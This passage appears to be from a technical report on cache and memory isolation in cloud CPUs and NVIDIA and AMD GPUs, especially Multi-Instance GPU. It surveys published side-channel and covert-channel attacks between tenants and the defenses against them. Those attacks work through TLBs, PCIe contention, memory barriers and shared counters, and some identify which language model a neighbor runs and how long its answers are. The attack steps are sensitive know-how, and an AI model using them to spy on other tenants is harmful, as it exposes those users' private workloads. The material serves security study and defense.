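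Amazon Science describes each request to the engine as a single step that changes the system from one state to another, and doesn't mention how long the step takes. Suppose a victim reads a large array only when a secret bit is 1. Those reads may push an attacker's data out of the L3 cache, but they don't change the contents of the attacker's memory or registers, so the attacker can't tell the two cases apart under the proof's definition. On a real processor, the attacker could distinguish them by timing its next accesses.

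These AWS accounts of the proof do not mention timing or caches, although some make claims broad enough to suggest that it covers them. Wilson promises "no unauthorized information flow between VMs" in a slide deck, and Chong and colleagues refer to an "expansive definition" of the observer. Saidi says the proof assumes correct hardware. A processor can meet that assumption and still leak through its cache, because its specification describes the results of instructions and not how long they take.

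The proof therefore almost certainly covers direct access to data, not side channels. It is still valuable because a mistake in the translation tables could expose a customer's entire memory at once. But it doesn't change who shares the L3 cache. Graviton5 has 192 MB of L3, an average of 1 MB per core. Customers who don't want to share it with others still have to choose a large enough instance or rent the whole server.

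## How can a GPU's cache and memory be divided between users?

Cloud providers leave the last-level cache of their CPUs undivided, but NVIDIA's larger graphics processing units (GPUs) have a built-in feature for dividing theirs, called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). MIG splits one GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own compute units, L2 cache slices and memory controllers. The GPUs that run AI models and scientific simulations are expensive, and a small job may use only a fraction of one, so their owners want several users to share each GPU.

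### Inside a GPU

*Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes the structure of NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU from 2022. The H100 has 132 compute units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each of which runs threads in groups of 32. Each SM has private L1 caches, and all the SMs share the L2 cache, the GPU's last-level cache, which is divided into slices.

A read that misses in an L1 cache travels over the crossbar, a network that connects the SMs to the L2 slices. If it also misses in the L2, a memory controller fetches the line from the GPU's DRAM, which is separate from the server's main memory. The H100 that Gu and colleagues tested had 80 GB of this memory and a 16-way, 50 MB L2 cache.

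A GPU gets its work from the CPU. A program on the CPU reserves GPU memory, copies its data there over PCIe (the link between a processor and its expansion cards) and launches one or more kernels. Here, a kernel is a function that runs on the GPU, not the core of an operating system. When the kernels finish, the program copies the results back.

Unlike CPU hardware, GPU hardware doesn't keep the private caches consistent, which matters for security. In *Invalidate+Compare*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024) had two SMs write different values to the same address. One SM then deleted the line from the L2 and from its own L1 cache. It read the old value from memory, while the other SM still read the value it had written.

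Because a GPU lets L1 copies differ in this way, it presumably doesn't need a coherence directory to track them, so it should lack the component that attackers used to get around Intel's CAT. Instead, when several SMs work on the same data, the program has to order their memory operations with special instructions, such as memory barriers, which make earlier memory operations finish before later ones start.

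### Spying through an undivided L2

By default, programs on an NVIDIA GPU take turns. A hardware scheduler gives each program a time slice, during which it can use the entire chip. Zhang and colleagues found that the GPU empties all the L1 caches whenever it switches programs. However, the L2 cache can still hold data from earlier turns, and they used this cache to spy on other programs.

Most CPU attacks time cache hits, but this is unreliable on a GPU because its clock speed varies so much. The RTX 3080, a gaming card, can run from 210 to 2,100 MHz. An L2 hit takes about 530 cycles at full speed, and an L2 miss takes about the same number at around 550 MHz.

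Zhang and colleagues avoided timers altogether. Their attack uses an instruction called *discard*, which deletes a line from the L2 without saving any changes to memory:

1. The attacker picks an address where the memory holds 0 and writes a 1 to it. The 1 stays in the L2, and the memory still holds 0.
2. The victim takes its turn. If its data pushes the attacker's line out of the L2, the hardware saves the 1 to memory.
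3. The attacker discards the line and reads the address again. A 0 means that the line was still in the L2, and a 1 means that something had evicted it.

A typical program uses nearly every L2 set during one time slice, so knowing that the victim used a particular set reveals very little. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how strongly the victim competed for each set. This was enough to identify which web pages a user opened and which keys they pressed on an on-screen keyboard, because the GPU draws both the pages and the keyboard.

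The attack worked on NVIDIA's Ampere and Ada Lovelace GPUs. The GPU could prevent it by also emptying the L2 cache at each switch, but this would slow programs down.

### Sharing without separate caches

Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs run on a GPU at the same time by merging them into a single context, the GPU's equivalent of a CPU process. NVIDIA's MIG user guide (2025) describes MPS as a service for cooperating programs, although some people also use it for unrelated ones. MPS stops programs from reading each other's memory and can limit each one to a percentage of the SMs. The programs still share the L2 cache, memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware, and an error in one can affect the others.

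A virtual GPU is a share of a GPU that the hypervisor presents to a virtual machine as a complete device. How well it isolates the virtual machine depends on how the hypervisor divides the hardware. Time-sliced virtual GPUs take turns using the whole chip. A MIG-backed virtual GPU can have its own MIG instance, which NVIDIA recommends for customers who need strong isolation. NVIDIA also allows several virtual machines to take turns within one MIG instance, and they share its L2 slices.

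| Method | Who runs at the same time | SMs | L2 cache and memory controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | One program | Users take turns | Shared |
| MPS | Up to 48 programs | Shared, with optional limits | Shared |
| Time-sliced virtual GPU | One virtual machine | Users take turns | Shared |
| MIG | Up to seven instances | Separate | Separate |
| Time-sliced virtual GPUs in MIG instances | One virtual machine per instance | Users of an instance take turns | Shared within an instance |

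Only MIG gives users separate parts of the L2 cache. The other methods leave it open to conflict and occupancy attacks.

### How MIG divides the chip

MIG first appeared in 2020 with the A100. For most of the GPUs that support it, NVIDIA divides the memory system into eight memory slices and the SMs into seven SM slices. A memory slice includes about an eighth of the GPU's memory together with the controllers and the part of the L2 cache that serve it. An administrator sets up an instance as follows:

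1. The administrator turns on MIG mode for the GPU. On the A100, this requires a reset.
2. The administrator chooses a profile, which is a permitted combination of SM slices and memory slices.
3. The driver looks for a free position on the chip where the profile fits. Existing instances can block a position even if enough slices are free in total.
4. The instance receives the SMs in its SM slices. It also receives its own crossbar ports, L2 slices, memory controllers and DRAM channels.
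5. The administrator assigns the instance to a program, container or virtual machine, which can use it like a small GPU.

A request from one instance therefore never needs another instance's L2 slices or memory controllers. MIG divides the crossbar ports, cache, controllers and DRAM together, whereas CAT divides only one stage of a CPU's path to memory. Microsoft's Marghera prototype resembles MIG in this respect, but Microsoft had to reverse-engineer the GPU's address functions, while NVIDIA designed the division into the hardware.

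Giving each MIG instance separate L2 slices should stop Prime+Probe. Gu and colleagues confirmed in tests that one instance cannot evict another's data from the L2, but they also found that memory barriers in one instance can slow down some loads in another. An administrator can change an instance only when it is idle, so the shares stay fixed while programs run. This avoids the leak that comes from resizing partitions to match demand.

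An administrator can divide a GPU instance further into compute instances, which have their own SMs but share the GPU instance's memory slices, including the L2 cache. Two users who distrust each other should therefore have separate GPU instances, not just separate compute instances.

### The smallest instance on an H100

The smallest H100 instance is called 1g.10gb, for one SM slice and 10 GB of memory. According to NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles*, it gets an eighth of the memory, an eighth of the L2 cache, a seventh of the SMs and one copy engine, a unit that moves data to and from the GPU. The fraction of SMs is approximate. *nvidia-smi*, a guide to NVIDIA's management tool, includes a listing from an H100 where the instance has 16 SMs, although a seventh of the GPU's 132 SMs would be nearly 19.

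Zhang and colleagues give the line size on NVIDIA GPUs as 128 bytes. A 50 MB cache with 16 ways then has 409,600 lines in 25,600 sets, and the rest of the division follows:

| | Whole H100 | One smallest instance | Seven smallest instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMs | 132 | 16 | 112 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 10 GB | 70 GB |
| L2 cache | 50 MB | 6.25 MB | 43.75 MB |
| L2 sets | 25,600 | 3,200 | 22,400 |
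| Ways in each set | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Copy engines | 8 | 1 | 7 |

Each instance keeps all 16 ways of the L2 cache. If NVIDIA had divided the cache by ways, as Intel does with CAT, seven equal shares would have had only two ways each.

Dividing by slices has a different cost. As with page coloring, a user who wants more cache has to take more memory too.

Some of the chip also goes unused. Seven of the smallest instances leave 20 SMs and 10 GB of memory idle, and users can't rent that memory because no SM slice remains to go with it. Conversely, two 3g.40gb instances take up all eight memory slices but only six of the seven SM slices, leaving the seventh without memory. Denneman (2026) therefore warns administrators in *MIG Partitioning, Placement Geometry, and Stranded Capacity* that free memory alone doesn't determine whether another instance can start.

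NVIDIA's H100 table may contain a mistake. It lists an eighth of the L2 cache for the 1g.20gb profile, which combines one SM slice with two memory slices. Each memory slice should include its own part of the L2, so this instance should have a quarter of the cache, as NVIDIA lists for the equivalent profile on the newer B200.

The small instances also limit what a user can run. At two bytes per parameter, a language model with about five billion parameters would fill a 10 GB instance, before counting the memory it needs while running. MIG mode turns off direct transfers between GPUs, so users can't use them to combine instances on several GPUs. Users of larger models need larger instances or whole GPUs.

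### What the instances still have in common

MIG divides the path between the SMs and the GPU's memory, but instances still depend on other hardware:

- **The PCIe link.** All data between the server and the GPU crosses the same link, whichever instance it belongs to. One instance's transfers can delay another's.
- **Parts of the TLB on older GPUs.** Gu and colleagues report that on the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, MIG did not divide the TLB. According to NVIDIA, the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, closes this gap.
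- **The server's CPU.** Each user's program also runs partly on the CPU, where it launches kernels and prepares data. Dividing the GPU does nothing to divide the CPU's last-level cache.
- **The chip itself.** The instances have a common power supply and cooling system, so a heavy load in one may affect the speed at which the others can run.

The PCIe link matters most to programs that move a lot of data. A language model that fits in GPU memory uses the link mainly when it loads, and afterwards only small amounts of text need to cross it.

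### What NVIDIA promises

NVIDIA presents MIG as protection for both speed and security. In the 2025 guide, it tells cloud providers that MIG "ensures one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients." Taken literally, this is close to the strict definition of isolation that researchers use in proofs. But in its explanation, NVIDIA promises only that each user gets predictable speed, with the same L2 space and memory bandwidth, even if a neighbor overloads its own share. That promise could hold while a neighbor still causes small delays that an attacker can measure.

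NVIDIA makes stronger claims for MIG in confidential computing, which protects a customer's data even from the cloud provider. The customer's virtual machine first checks cryptographic evidence that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. The two then encrypt everything they send each other over PCIe. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 lists cache side channels among the threats that this system mitigates.

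The H100's second-generation MIG was supposed to bring this protection to individual instances. In its first H100 paper on the subject, NVIDIA said that every H100 would support confidential computing for virtual machines with access to one whole GPU, several GPUs or part of one. NVIDIA also advertises the Hopper generation as "securely isolating each instance with confidential computing."

### Confidential computing still needs a whole GPU

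Customers cannot yet use this combination. NVIDIA had not released a driver for it when Gu and colleagues wrote their paper, which appeared at a 2026 conference. In release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) supported either one whole GPU for each confidential virtual machine or eight Hopper GPUs in a single machine, and did not support MPS with confidential computing.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes only whole-GPU arrangements and states that virtual machines don't share the GPUs. Its section on side channels deals with the server's remote-management controller and with performance counters, which confidential computing turns off because they could reveal what a program is doing. The section doesn't discuss cache timing between tenants, which matters less if each GPU has only one tenant.

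The change confused some customers. In *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user noticed that the newer paper no longer listed several tenants on one GPU as a use. In another thread, *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a user couldn't turn on MIG and confidential computing together. A reply said that NVIDIA did not currently support the combination, regardless of what its advertising said.

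NVIDIA has kept this restriction in newer documents. Its *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, part of a design for confidential containers that uses software versions from 2026, lists MIG and virtual GPUs as unsupported. Its *Supported Platforms* lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 for these containers, all as whole GPUs.

Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation, also supports MIG and confidential computing separately. It allows up to seven MIG instances, as earlier generations do. NVIDIA says that confidential computing on its Vera Rubin NVL72 system covers the full rack of 72 GPUs. This helps customers who need many GPUs at once, but not those who want a fraction of one. Rubin is not on the list of supported platforms for confidential containers, so there is no good evidence yet that it can protect individual MIG instances with confidential computing.

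For now, a customer who chooses confidential computing gets a GPU that no other customer is using. This costs more than renting an instance on a shared GPU, but it prevents leaks between customers through the L2 cache and memory controllers.

### AMD's partition modes

AMD's MI300X can also act as several smaller GPUs. Gu and colleagues compare its Core Partitioned X-celerator (CPX) mode to MIG, but had no AMD GPU to test it on.

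AMD's MI300X has eight compute chiplets, each with its own L2 cache. Normally all eight work together as one GPU. In CPX mode, each chiplet appears as a separate GPU, so programs on different partitions don't share an L2 cache. However, the chip has another level of cache, the 256 MB Infinity Cache, between the chiplets and memory.

A separate setting controls how the partitions use memory. In NPS1 mode, the GPU spreads data across all its memory, and every partition uses all the memory controllers and all of the Infinity Cache. In NPS4 mode, the GPU divides its 192 GB of memory into four quarters of 48 GB. If there are eight partitions, every two share a quarter and the cache in front of it. To separate users as fully as MIG does, the GPU's owner would have to give both of those partitions to the same user.

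These modes mainly improve speed, because a program's data stays closer to the chiplet that uses it. They could also reduce leaks between users, but a setting that improves performance doesn't necessarily provide a security boundary, as CAT showed on Intel's processors.

### Coloring a GPU's memory

Software can divide a GPU's L2 cache and memory by page coloring, even on models without MIG. In *Fractional GPUs* (2019), Jain, Baek and colleagues wanted to make GPUs predictable enough for systems such as self-driving cars. They found that dividing only the SMs, as MPS can, was not enough, because competition from other programs made memory operations more than ten times slower in the worst case.

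NVIDIA doesn't publish how its GPUs map addresses to cache sets and DRAM, so Jain and colleagues worked out the mapping from timing tests. They then gave each program its own streaming multiprocessors (SMs) and used page coloring to keep the programs' data in separate parts of the L2 cache and DRAM. The variation in programs' running times fell from 135% with NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) to 9%.

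SGDRC, a system from 2025, uses similar coloring to divide memory channels between neural networks that run on the same GPU. It aims to keep urgent requests fast while less urgent work uses the remaining capacity. Unlike MIG, it can change the shares while programs run, so it could leak information the way resized cache partitions on a CPU do.

Both systems are designed for consistent speed, not secrecy. Coloring also cannot divide the crossbar, just as it cannot divide a CPU's interconnect, so a version designed for security would need another way to stop users from detecting each other's traffic there.

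### Who shares a GPU in the cloud?

Gu and colleagues write that cloud providers often rely on features like MIG to share GPUs safely. But the providers' own instructions often describe one customer renting a whole GPU and dividing it.

Scaleway, a French cloud company, leaves MIG off by default. Customers can turn it on by logging in to their rented GPU server as the administrator. AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* explains how customers can use MIG in their own clusters, which run many containers across several servers. According to AWS, a workload on one MIG instance cannot affect a workload on another.

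In these cases, the instances separate programs that belong to the same customer. A leak between them may not matter if one company runs everything for its own staff, but it matters much more if the customer serves clients of its own, for example by running a private language model for each client on separate instances of one GPU.

Some clouds rent out fractions of a GPU. Azure offers virtual machines with as little as a sixth of an NVIDIA A10, and AWS offers some with an eighth of an L4. Such small shares would make little commercial sense unless other customers could rent the rest, so different customers probably share a GPU.

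NVIDIA does not list the A10 or the L4 as supporting MIG, so the providers must divide them another way, most likely with time-sliced virtual GPUs. Customers would then have separate memory but take turns using the same L2 cache. Unless the provider clears that cache at each switch, customers who rent the smallest shares would get less cache isolation than a single customer can set up with MIG between its own programs on an H100.

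## Do partitioned GPUs stop attacks between users?

MIG stops attacks that work by evicting another user's data from the L2 cache. But researchers have found other leaks between instances, some through hardware that MIG doesn't divide and one through an operation that crosses the partition. These leaks have mostly revealed what kind of work another user is doing, such as which language model they are running.

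### What MIG blocks

Gu and colleagues tested the L2 partition on an H100 with two instances. In one instance, they built an eviction set for every L2 set assigned to it, filled those sets with their own data, waited, and checked which lines were missing. Meanwhile, a program in the other instance repeatedly read and wrote memory. They ran the check 1,000 times, and the other program's reads and writes never evicted a line. Prime+Probe and occupancy attacks both depend on evictions, so neither should work between instances through the L2.

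The one exception was that the GPU flushes the L2 cache in every instance when a program ends and the driver destroys its context. An attacker could use this to detect that a program in another instance has finished, but most programs trigger the flush only once, so it reveals very little.

The researchers also ran NVIDIA's profiler, which counts a program's L2 requests, on a program that only incremented a counter in a loop. Loads and stores in the other instance did not change the profiler's counts, whether they hit or missed in that instance's L2.

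These tests provide little evidence about the memory controllers. The neighbor's misses went through its own controllers to DRAM, but neither test timed the other instance's reads from DRAM, so neither could have detected a delay there. Zhang, Allen and colleagues left the controllers out of their study of MIG, *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), because they thought NVIDIA had solid evidence that the controllers were divided between instances. Miao, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Veiled Pathways* (2024) that side channels through a GPU's memory controllers and crossbar had still not been thoroughly studied. None of these studies found a leak through the controllers of separate instances, though none looked closely for one.

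### The TLB that Ampere GPUs share

Zhang and colleagues looked instead at the TLBs, which cache address mappings. In NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs, small groups of SMs have their own first-level and second-level TLBs, and the whole chip shares the third-level TLB. MIG did not divide that level, so every instance could evict the others' mappings from it.

NVIDIA does not publish the structure of these TLBs, so the researchers found a way to test it:

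1. They accessed a page, which made the GPU store the page's mapping in the TLB.
2. They changed the mapping in the page table in GPU memory but left the old copy in the TLB.
3. They accessed a group of other addresses.
4. They accessed the page again. If the GPU used the new mapping, the other addresses had evicted the old one from the TLB.

By varying the addresses in the third step, they worked out how many sets and ways each TLB had and how the GPU mapped addresses to sets.

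In a test on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rents out MIG instances, a covert channel through the last-level TLB carried up to 31 Kb/s with about 99.8% accuracy. It still carried more than 25 Kb/s while the sending tenant was training a neural network.

Spying on a neighbor that doesn't cooperate was harder because the upper-level TLBs cover so much memory that ordinary programs rarely need the last level. But in a preliminary test, the researchers identified with 100% accuracy which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbor was using. Gu and colleagues point out that the attack works only while the victim is loading its model.

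Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. Gu and colleagues cite NVIDIA's statement that the Hopper generation fixes it, but they report no test of their own.

### Contention on the PCIe link

Miao and colleagues divided an A100 into seven instances and copied data from the server's main memory to one of them. The copy time grew roughly in proportion to the number of instances copying data at the same time. MIG doesn't reserve PCIe bandwidth for individual instances.

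A sender can therefore signal a 1 by copying data and a 0 by doing nothing, while a receiver in another instance times its own copies. The fastest version of this covert channel carried 6.8 Kb/s with an error rate of 3.3%.

The researchers also identified which of 12 language models a neighbor was running, with 93.75% accuracy. The neighbor kept part of each model in the server's main memory and moved it to the GPU when needed, a method called offloading. Each model produced a different pattern of PCIe traffic, which the attacker read through an NVIDIA monitoring function that any user could call. A provider could block the function, but an attacker might still learn something by timing copies, as the covert channel's receiver did.

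The side channel depends heavily on offloading, because a model that fits in GPU memory hardly uses the link while it answers requests. The tested models included BERT and GPT-2, which are small enough to fit in a MIG instance, so a real user would have little reason to offload them. Giving each instance a fixed share of the link would prevent the leak, but it would waste the bandwidth reserved for idle instances.

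Miao and colleagues also found that launching a kernel raises the GPU's memory clock speed, which other programs can observe. They used this to send 0.5 bits per second between programs on a desktop GPU with MPS. Dividing the memory would not close this channel if all the parts still used the same clock, but Miao and colleagues didn't test the channel with MIG.

### Why memory barriers cross the partition

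The leak that Gu and colleagues found on the H100 has a different cause. MIG does divide the L2 cache, but one kind of request affects every part of it.

A memory barrier enforces the order of memory operations within a certain scope, which may be a single block of threads, the whole GPU or the whole system. Gu and colleagues ran barriers on 1,024 threads in one instance and profiled the simple counting program in the other:

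| Scope of the neighbor's barriers | Barriers counted in the other instance |
|---|---|
| No barriers | Fewer than 1,000 |
| One block of threads | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Whole system | 104,000 |
| Whole GPU | 194,000 |

The counting program issued no barriers itself. The researchers concluded that a barrier with a wide scope triggers operations in the L2 slices of all instances, and that the profiler wrongly attributes these operations to the program it is measuring. The hardware apparently interprets "the whole GPU" as the physical chip instead of the instance.

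Most programs rarely use barrier instructions directly, but the driver can trigger barriers when it does work for them. On the H100, this happens when a program launches a kernel, creates or destroys a context, or copies, clears or frees GPU memory. Gu and colleagues do not explain why a launch needs a barrier. One plausible reason is that earlier writes must finish before the new kernel reads the data.

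An attacker usually can't use the profiler, because it requires special privileges. The researchers therefore looked for an effect on timing:

1. The attacker runs about 12,000 threads in its own instance.
2. Each thread loads different data from the attacker's part of the L2, using a special load instruction that seems to enforce a stricter order of memory operations.
3. The attacker averages the loading times across all the threads.
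4. A higher average suggests that another instance is issuing barriers.

When the neighbor launched kernels continuously, these loads took 0.7% longer on average, or about 11 cycles on a load of roughly 1,570. Ordinary loads slowed by 0.6%, but individual measurements varied too widely to be reliable.

The attacker's data stays in the cache throughout, so the attack doesn't reveal which addresses the neighbor uses. It reveals only the timing and frequency of the neighbor's barriers, which in most programs mainly reflect kernel launches.

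One instance deliberately sends data by launching kernels for a 1 and staying idle for a 0. After allowing for errors, this covert channel carried at most 1.57 Kb/s, about a twentieth as fast as the TLB channel on Ampere.

### What kernel launches reveal about a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Each step of its calculation uses several kernels, and one run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, launched about 19,000 of them. Some kernels take longer than others, so each model has its own pattern of launch times.

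To test whether an attacker could recognize this rhythm, Gu and colleagues recorded 20 small language models on the H100. They made 300 three-second recordings of each model with varying prompts, measuring the loading time every 0.2 milliseconds. A neural network trained on some of the recordings identified the models in the rest with an F1 score of 94.28%. (F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalizes both false identifications and missed ones.) Random guessing would be right about 5% of the time.

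The recordings also show how long the model's answer is. A language model processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decode). Prefill uses longer kernels than decode and launches them less often, so an attacker can see when the model switches from one to the other.

Each extra token of output lengthens the decode stage. GPT-Neo took about 1.8 seconds to produce 31 tokens, or roughly 58 milliseconds per token. The attacker takes a measurement every 0.2 milliseconds, or about 290 per token, so a difference of one token is easy to see. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the attack found the exact length 97.4% of the time.

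Prompt length is harder to determine because the model processes all the prompt's tokens together in the prefill stage. With Llama 3.2 1B, this stage was so short that the length was very difficult to estimate.

Gu and colleagues tested several other uses of the same signal:

| What the attacker tried to learn | Possible answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a prompt to GPT-Neo | Steps of about 15 tokens | Over 90% accuracy |
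| Prompt to a mixture-of-experts model | 20 known prompts | 99% F1 |
| Traffic in a camera image | Light or heavy | 83% F1 |
| Social network under analysis | 5 known networks | 98.4% F1 |

The attack on a mixture-of-experts model comes closest to revealing what a user wrote. Such a model sends each token to only some of its internal networks, called experts, so different prompts produce different patterns of work. All 20 prompts had the same number of tokens, so the attacker could not tell them apart by length. But the attacker had recorded every prompt in advance and only had to recognize which one the victim used. Reading an unknown prompt would be much harder, and the researchers did not attempt it.

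### When the attack becomes less useful

The researchers assumed that the victim processes one request at a time. Services with many users usually process several requests as a batch. An attacker may be able to see when each answer ends, but can't tell which prompt it belongs to. Gu and colleagues argue that MIG users are less likely to use large batches, because services with heavy demand tend to need at least a whole GPU.

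Other tenants also add noise, since the attacker can't tell whose barriers it has detected. When one other tenant launched 1,000 kernels per second, the covert channel's capacity fell from 1.57 to 1.30 Kb/s. With two tenants launching 3,000 each, it fell to 0.77 Kb/s.

Gu and colleagues do not say how much this noise would reduce the accuracy of identifying a model. If GPT-Neo launched its 19,000 kernels in about three seconds, the length of each recording, it averaged more than 6,000 launches per second. A neighbor running its own language model could therefore create more noise than any neighbor in the test.

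The leak also depends on the GPU generation. The H200, also a Hopper GPU, leaked in the same way as the H100. On the Ampere A30 and A100, barriers still crossed between instances, but launching a kernel did not trigger them. The covert channel still worked on Ampere, but the attacks on language models did not. Ampere GPUs have the shared TLB, so choosing an older GPU is not a complete solution.

### Defenses against the barrier attack

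A customer could hide its kernel launches by renting a second instance and issuing barriers there at random. The second instance costs money, and the extra barriers might slightly slow other tenants. Issuing them in the instance that runs the model would avoid the second rental, but barriers slow memory operations much more within their own instance than in others.

Developers could also combine many short kernels into a few long ones, which would leave an attacker fewer launches to observe. This takes a lot of work, particularly for programs that depend on NVIDIA's closed-source libraries, which use many short kernels.

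NVIDIA could fix the leak most directly by limiting each barrier to the instance that issued it. Gu and colleagues reported the leak to NVIDIA in June 2025. NVIDIA gave them no details of any plan to fix Hopper GPUs, but said that its newer Blackwell generation isolates MIG instances more strongly and makes the attacker's signal weaker relative to the noise. Those changes should make the attack harder, but some signal may remain, and the researchers did not test a Blackwell GPU.

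They also informed AMD, which investigated and said it planned to advise customers to follow its usual recommendations against side channels.

### Shared counters on Grace Hopper

NVIDIA's GH200, also called Grace Hopper, combines an Arm CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, and the system moves data the GPU uses often into the GPU's own memory. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) showed that this feature leaks information between MIG instances.

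The GPU has 256 counters, arranged in eight sets of 32. Each counter tracks how often the GPU accesses one 2 MB region of CPU memory. When a counter reaches 256, the driver moves the 64 KB page that the GPU has just accessed. All instances share the counters, so an attacker can use them much like a cache:

1. The attacker accesses one of its pages 254 times.
2. It waits while the victim runs. If the victim uses enough regions that map to the same set of counters, the attacker loses its counter.
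3. The attacker accesses the page two more times.
4. If the page moves to GPU memory, the counter survived. If the page stays where it is, the victim probably evicted the counter.

As a covert channel, this carried 8.5 Kb/s with a 1.5% error rate. Using two sets of counters raised the speed to 15.5 Kb/s and the error rate to about 5%. The side-channel version works only if the victim's GPU program uses CPU memory in this way, and the researchers modified their test programs to do so.

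They found another leak in the driver, which handles requests from all instances. If a neighbor keeps the driver busy, the attacker's page takes longer to move. By measuring this delay, they identified which of 20 language models a neighbor was running, with up to 94% accuracy. They also estimated how many tokens Gemma 3 1B processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

These results came from training and testing on the same system. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained their classifier on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another provider's machine, its accuracy at identifying the models fell to 72%. That is still far above the 5% expected from guessing, and it is probably closer to what an attacker could achieve on an unfamiliar server.

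NVIDIA replied that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its high-speed connection between processors. The researchers answered that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection. It does require tenants to use the same driver, as they do when each has a container with its own MIG instance. Virtual GPUs would give each tenant a separate driver, but the researchers say NVIDIA does not yet support them on Arm systems.

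The hardware already has eight sets of counters, enough to give each of seven instances its own if NVIDIA changed how the GPU assigns them. Separating the driver's work would be harder. Even virtual GPUs rely on shared management software, so delays might appear in that software instead.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues also cite MIGraine, an attack that uses page faults to leak information between MIG instances, even when each instance belongs to a separate virtual GPU. But NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU* says that work on such virtual GPUs runs "without competing for shared resources."

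### Virtual GPUs that take turns

Time-sliced virtual GPUs also leak through the TLB. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) found that the last-level TLB on an NVIDIA A10 can still hold traces of one virtual machine's activity when the next virtual machine's turn begins.

They used a form of Prime+Probe, in which the attacker primes the TLB during one turn and probes it in the next. The main difficulty was having enough memory to fill the TLB. The last-level TLB has 256 sets with eight entries each, and every entry holds the mappings of 16 pages. General-purpose GPU programs in these virtual machines use 2 MB pages, so covering the whole TLB would take:

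256 × 8 × 16 × 2 MB = 64 GB

An A10 virtual GPU typically has only 4 to 12 GB of memory. Graphics software can reserve memory in 64 KB pages and then hand it to a general-purpose program. These smaller pages reduce the memory requirement to 2 GB.

In one test, the attack detected hidden opponents in the video game Counter-Strike 2. In another, it identified the web pages a user opened on a virtual desktop with up to 91% accuracy. Virtual GPUs made this easier because each program used the same virtual addresses every time it ran, even when the operating system was set to randomize them.

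Emptying the TLB at each switch should prevent this leak, as it does for CPU cores in seL4's time protection. Each tenant would then have to reload its mappings, however. NVIDIA told Jin and colleagues that it did not consider the issue a bug but would improve TLB isolation in newer GPUs.

This attack applies to a type of GPU sharing that cloud providers already sell. Jin and colleagues list Azure's A10 machines and virtual machines from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr as examples.

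### Leaks between whole GPUs

Renting a whole GPU prevents other tenants from sharing its L2 cache by running programs on the same GPU, but GPUs in the same server may still be connected. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which a program on one GPU could spy through another GPU's L2 cache if it had access to that GPU's memory. A provider can prevent this by denying tenants access to each other's GPUs.

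Competition for the connections themselves is harder to remove. *NVBleed* (2025) describes a covert channel between two GPUs that share NVLink connections, which carried more than 70 Kb/s with an error rate of 4.78%. Within one virtual machine, the researchers also identified which of 18 applications was running, with F1 scores of up to 97.78%. An attack on Blender, a 3D graphics program, worked even between separate virtual machines on Google Cloud, with F1 scores above 88%.

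MIG can't prevent these leaks because it divides the inside of one GPU, not the links between GPUs. The risk is mostly to customers who rent whole GPUs, since MIG mode turns off direct transfers between GPUs. Such a customer could avoid sharing the links by renting every connected GPU.

### How the guarantees compare with those on CPUs

MIG is much more thorough than Intel's CAT, the closest equivalent that CPU buyers can use today:

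| | Skylake-SP with CAT | H100 with MIG |
|---|---|---|
| What the feature divides | LLC ways | SMs, crossbar ports, L2 slices, memory controllers and DRAM |
| Known gaps | Coherence directory, interconnect, memory controllers and DRAM | PCIe link and effects of memory barriers |
| What the manufacturer promises | Predictable speed | Predictable speed and security |
| Best covert channel through the divided cache system | About 23 Kb/s (estimate) | 1.57 Kb/s |

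The covert channel figures come from different tests and don't measure how much an attacker could learn from an unwilling victim. What each leak reveals matters more. Even with CAT, an attack on Skylake-SP's directory shows which set a victim used, and this kind of leak can expose a key in badly written software. The barrier attack on the H100 reveals only the timing of a neighbor's operations. MIG therefore protects programs whose memory addresses depend on a secret better than CAT does against the known attacks.

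CPU attacks have also produced more damaging results than the attacks between MIG instances described here, none of which recovered a key or the text of an unknown prompt. On CPUs, researchers recovered almost all the bits of a GnuPG key through Flush+Reload and most of the bits of a signing nonce on Google Cloud Run, but neither victim had a cache partition. The 2024 test with CAT turned on demonstrated only a covert channel.

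Part of this difference arises because the researchers mostly attacked AI models, since GPUs seldom handle encryption keys. Details of the workload can also be private for people who use these models. The length of an answer may suggest whether someone asked for a summary or a long essay, and if a service uses a specialized model, identifying that model may reveal what the service is for.

The lack of more serious attacks on MIG is also weaker evidence of security than it would be on a CPU, because outsiders know less about GPUs. Intel doesn't document its directory or slice hash, but the structure of CPU page tables is public. Zhang and colleagues had to work out the page tables of recent NVIDIA GPUs partly from driver code and memory dumps. NVIDIA keeps its GPUs' native instruction set proprietary, and Gu and colleagues found no official explanation of the load instruction that made their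 attack reliable. They reported the barrier leak three years after NVIDIA introduced the H100.

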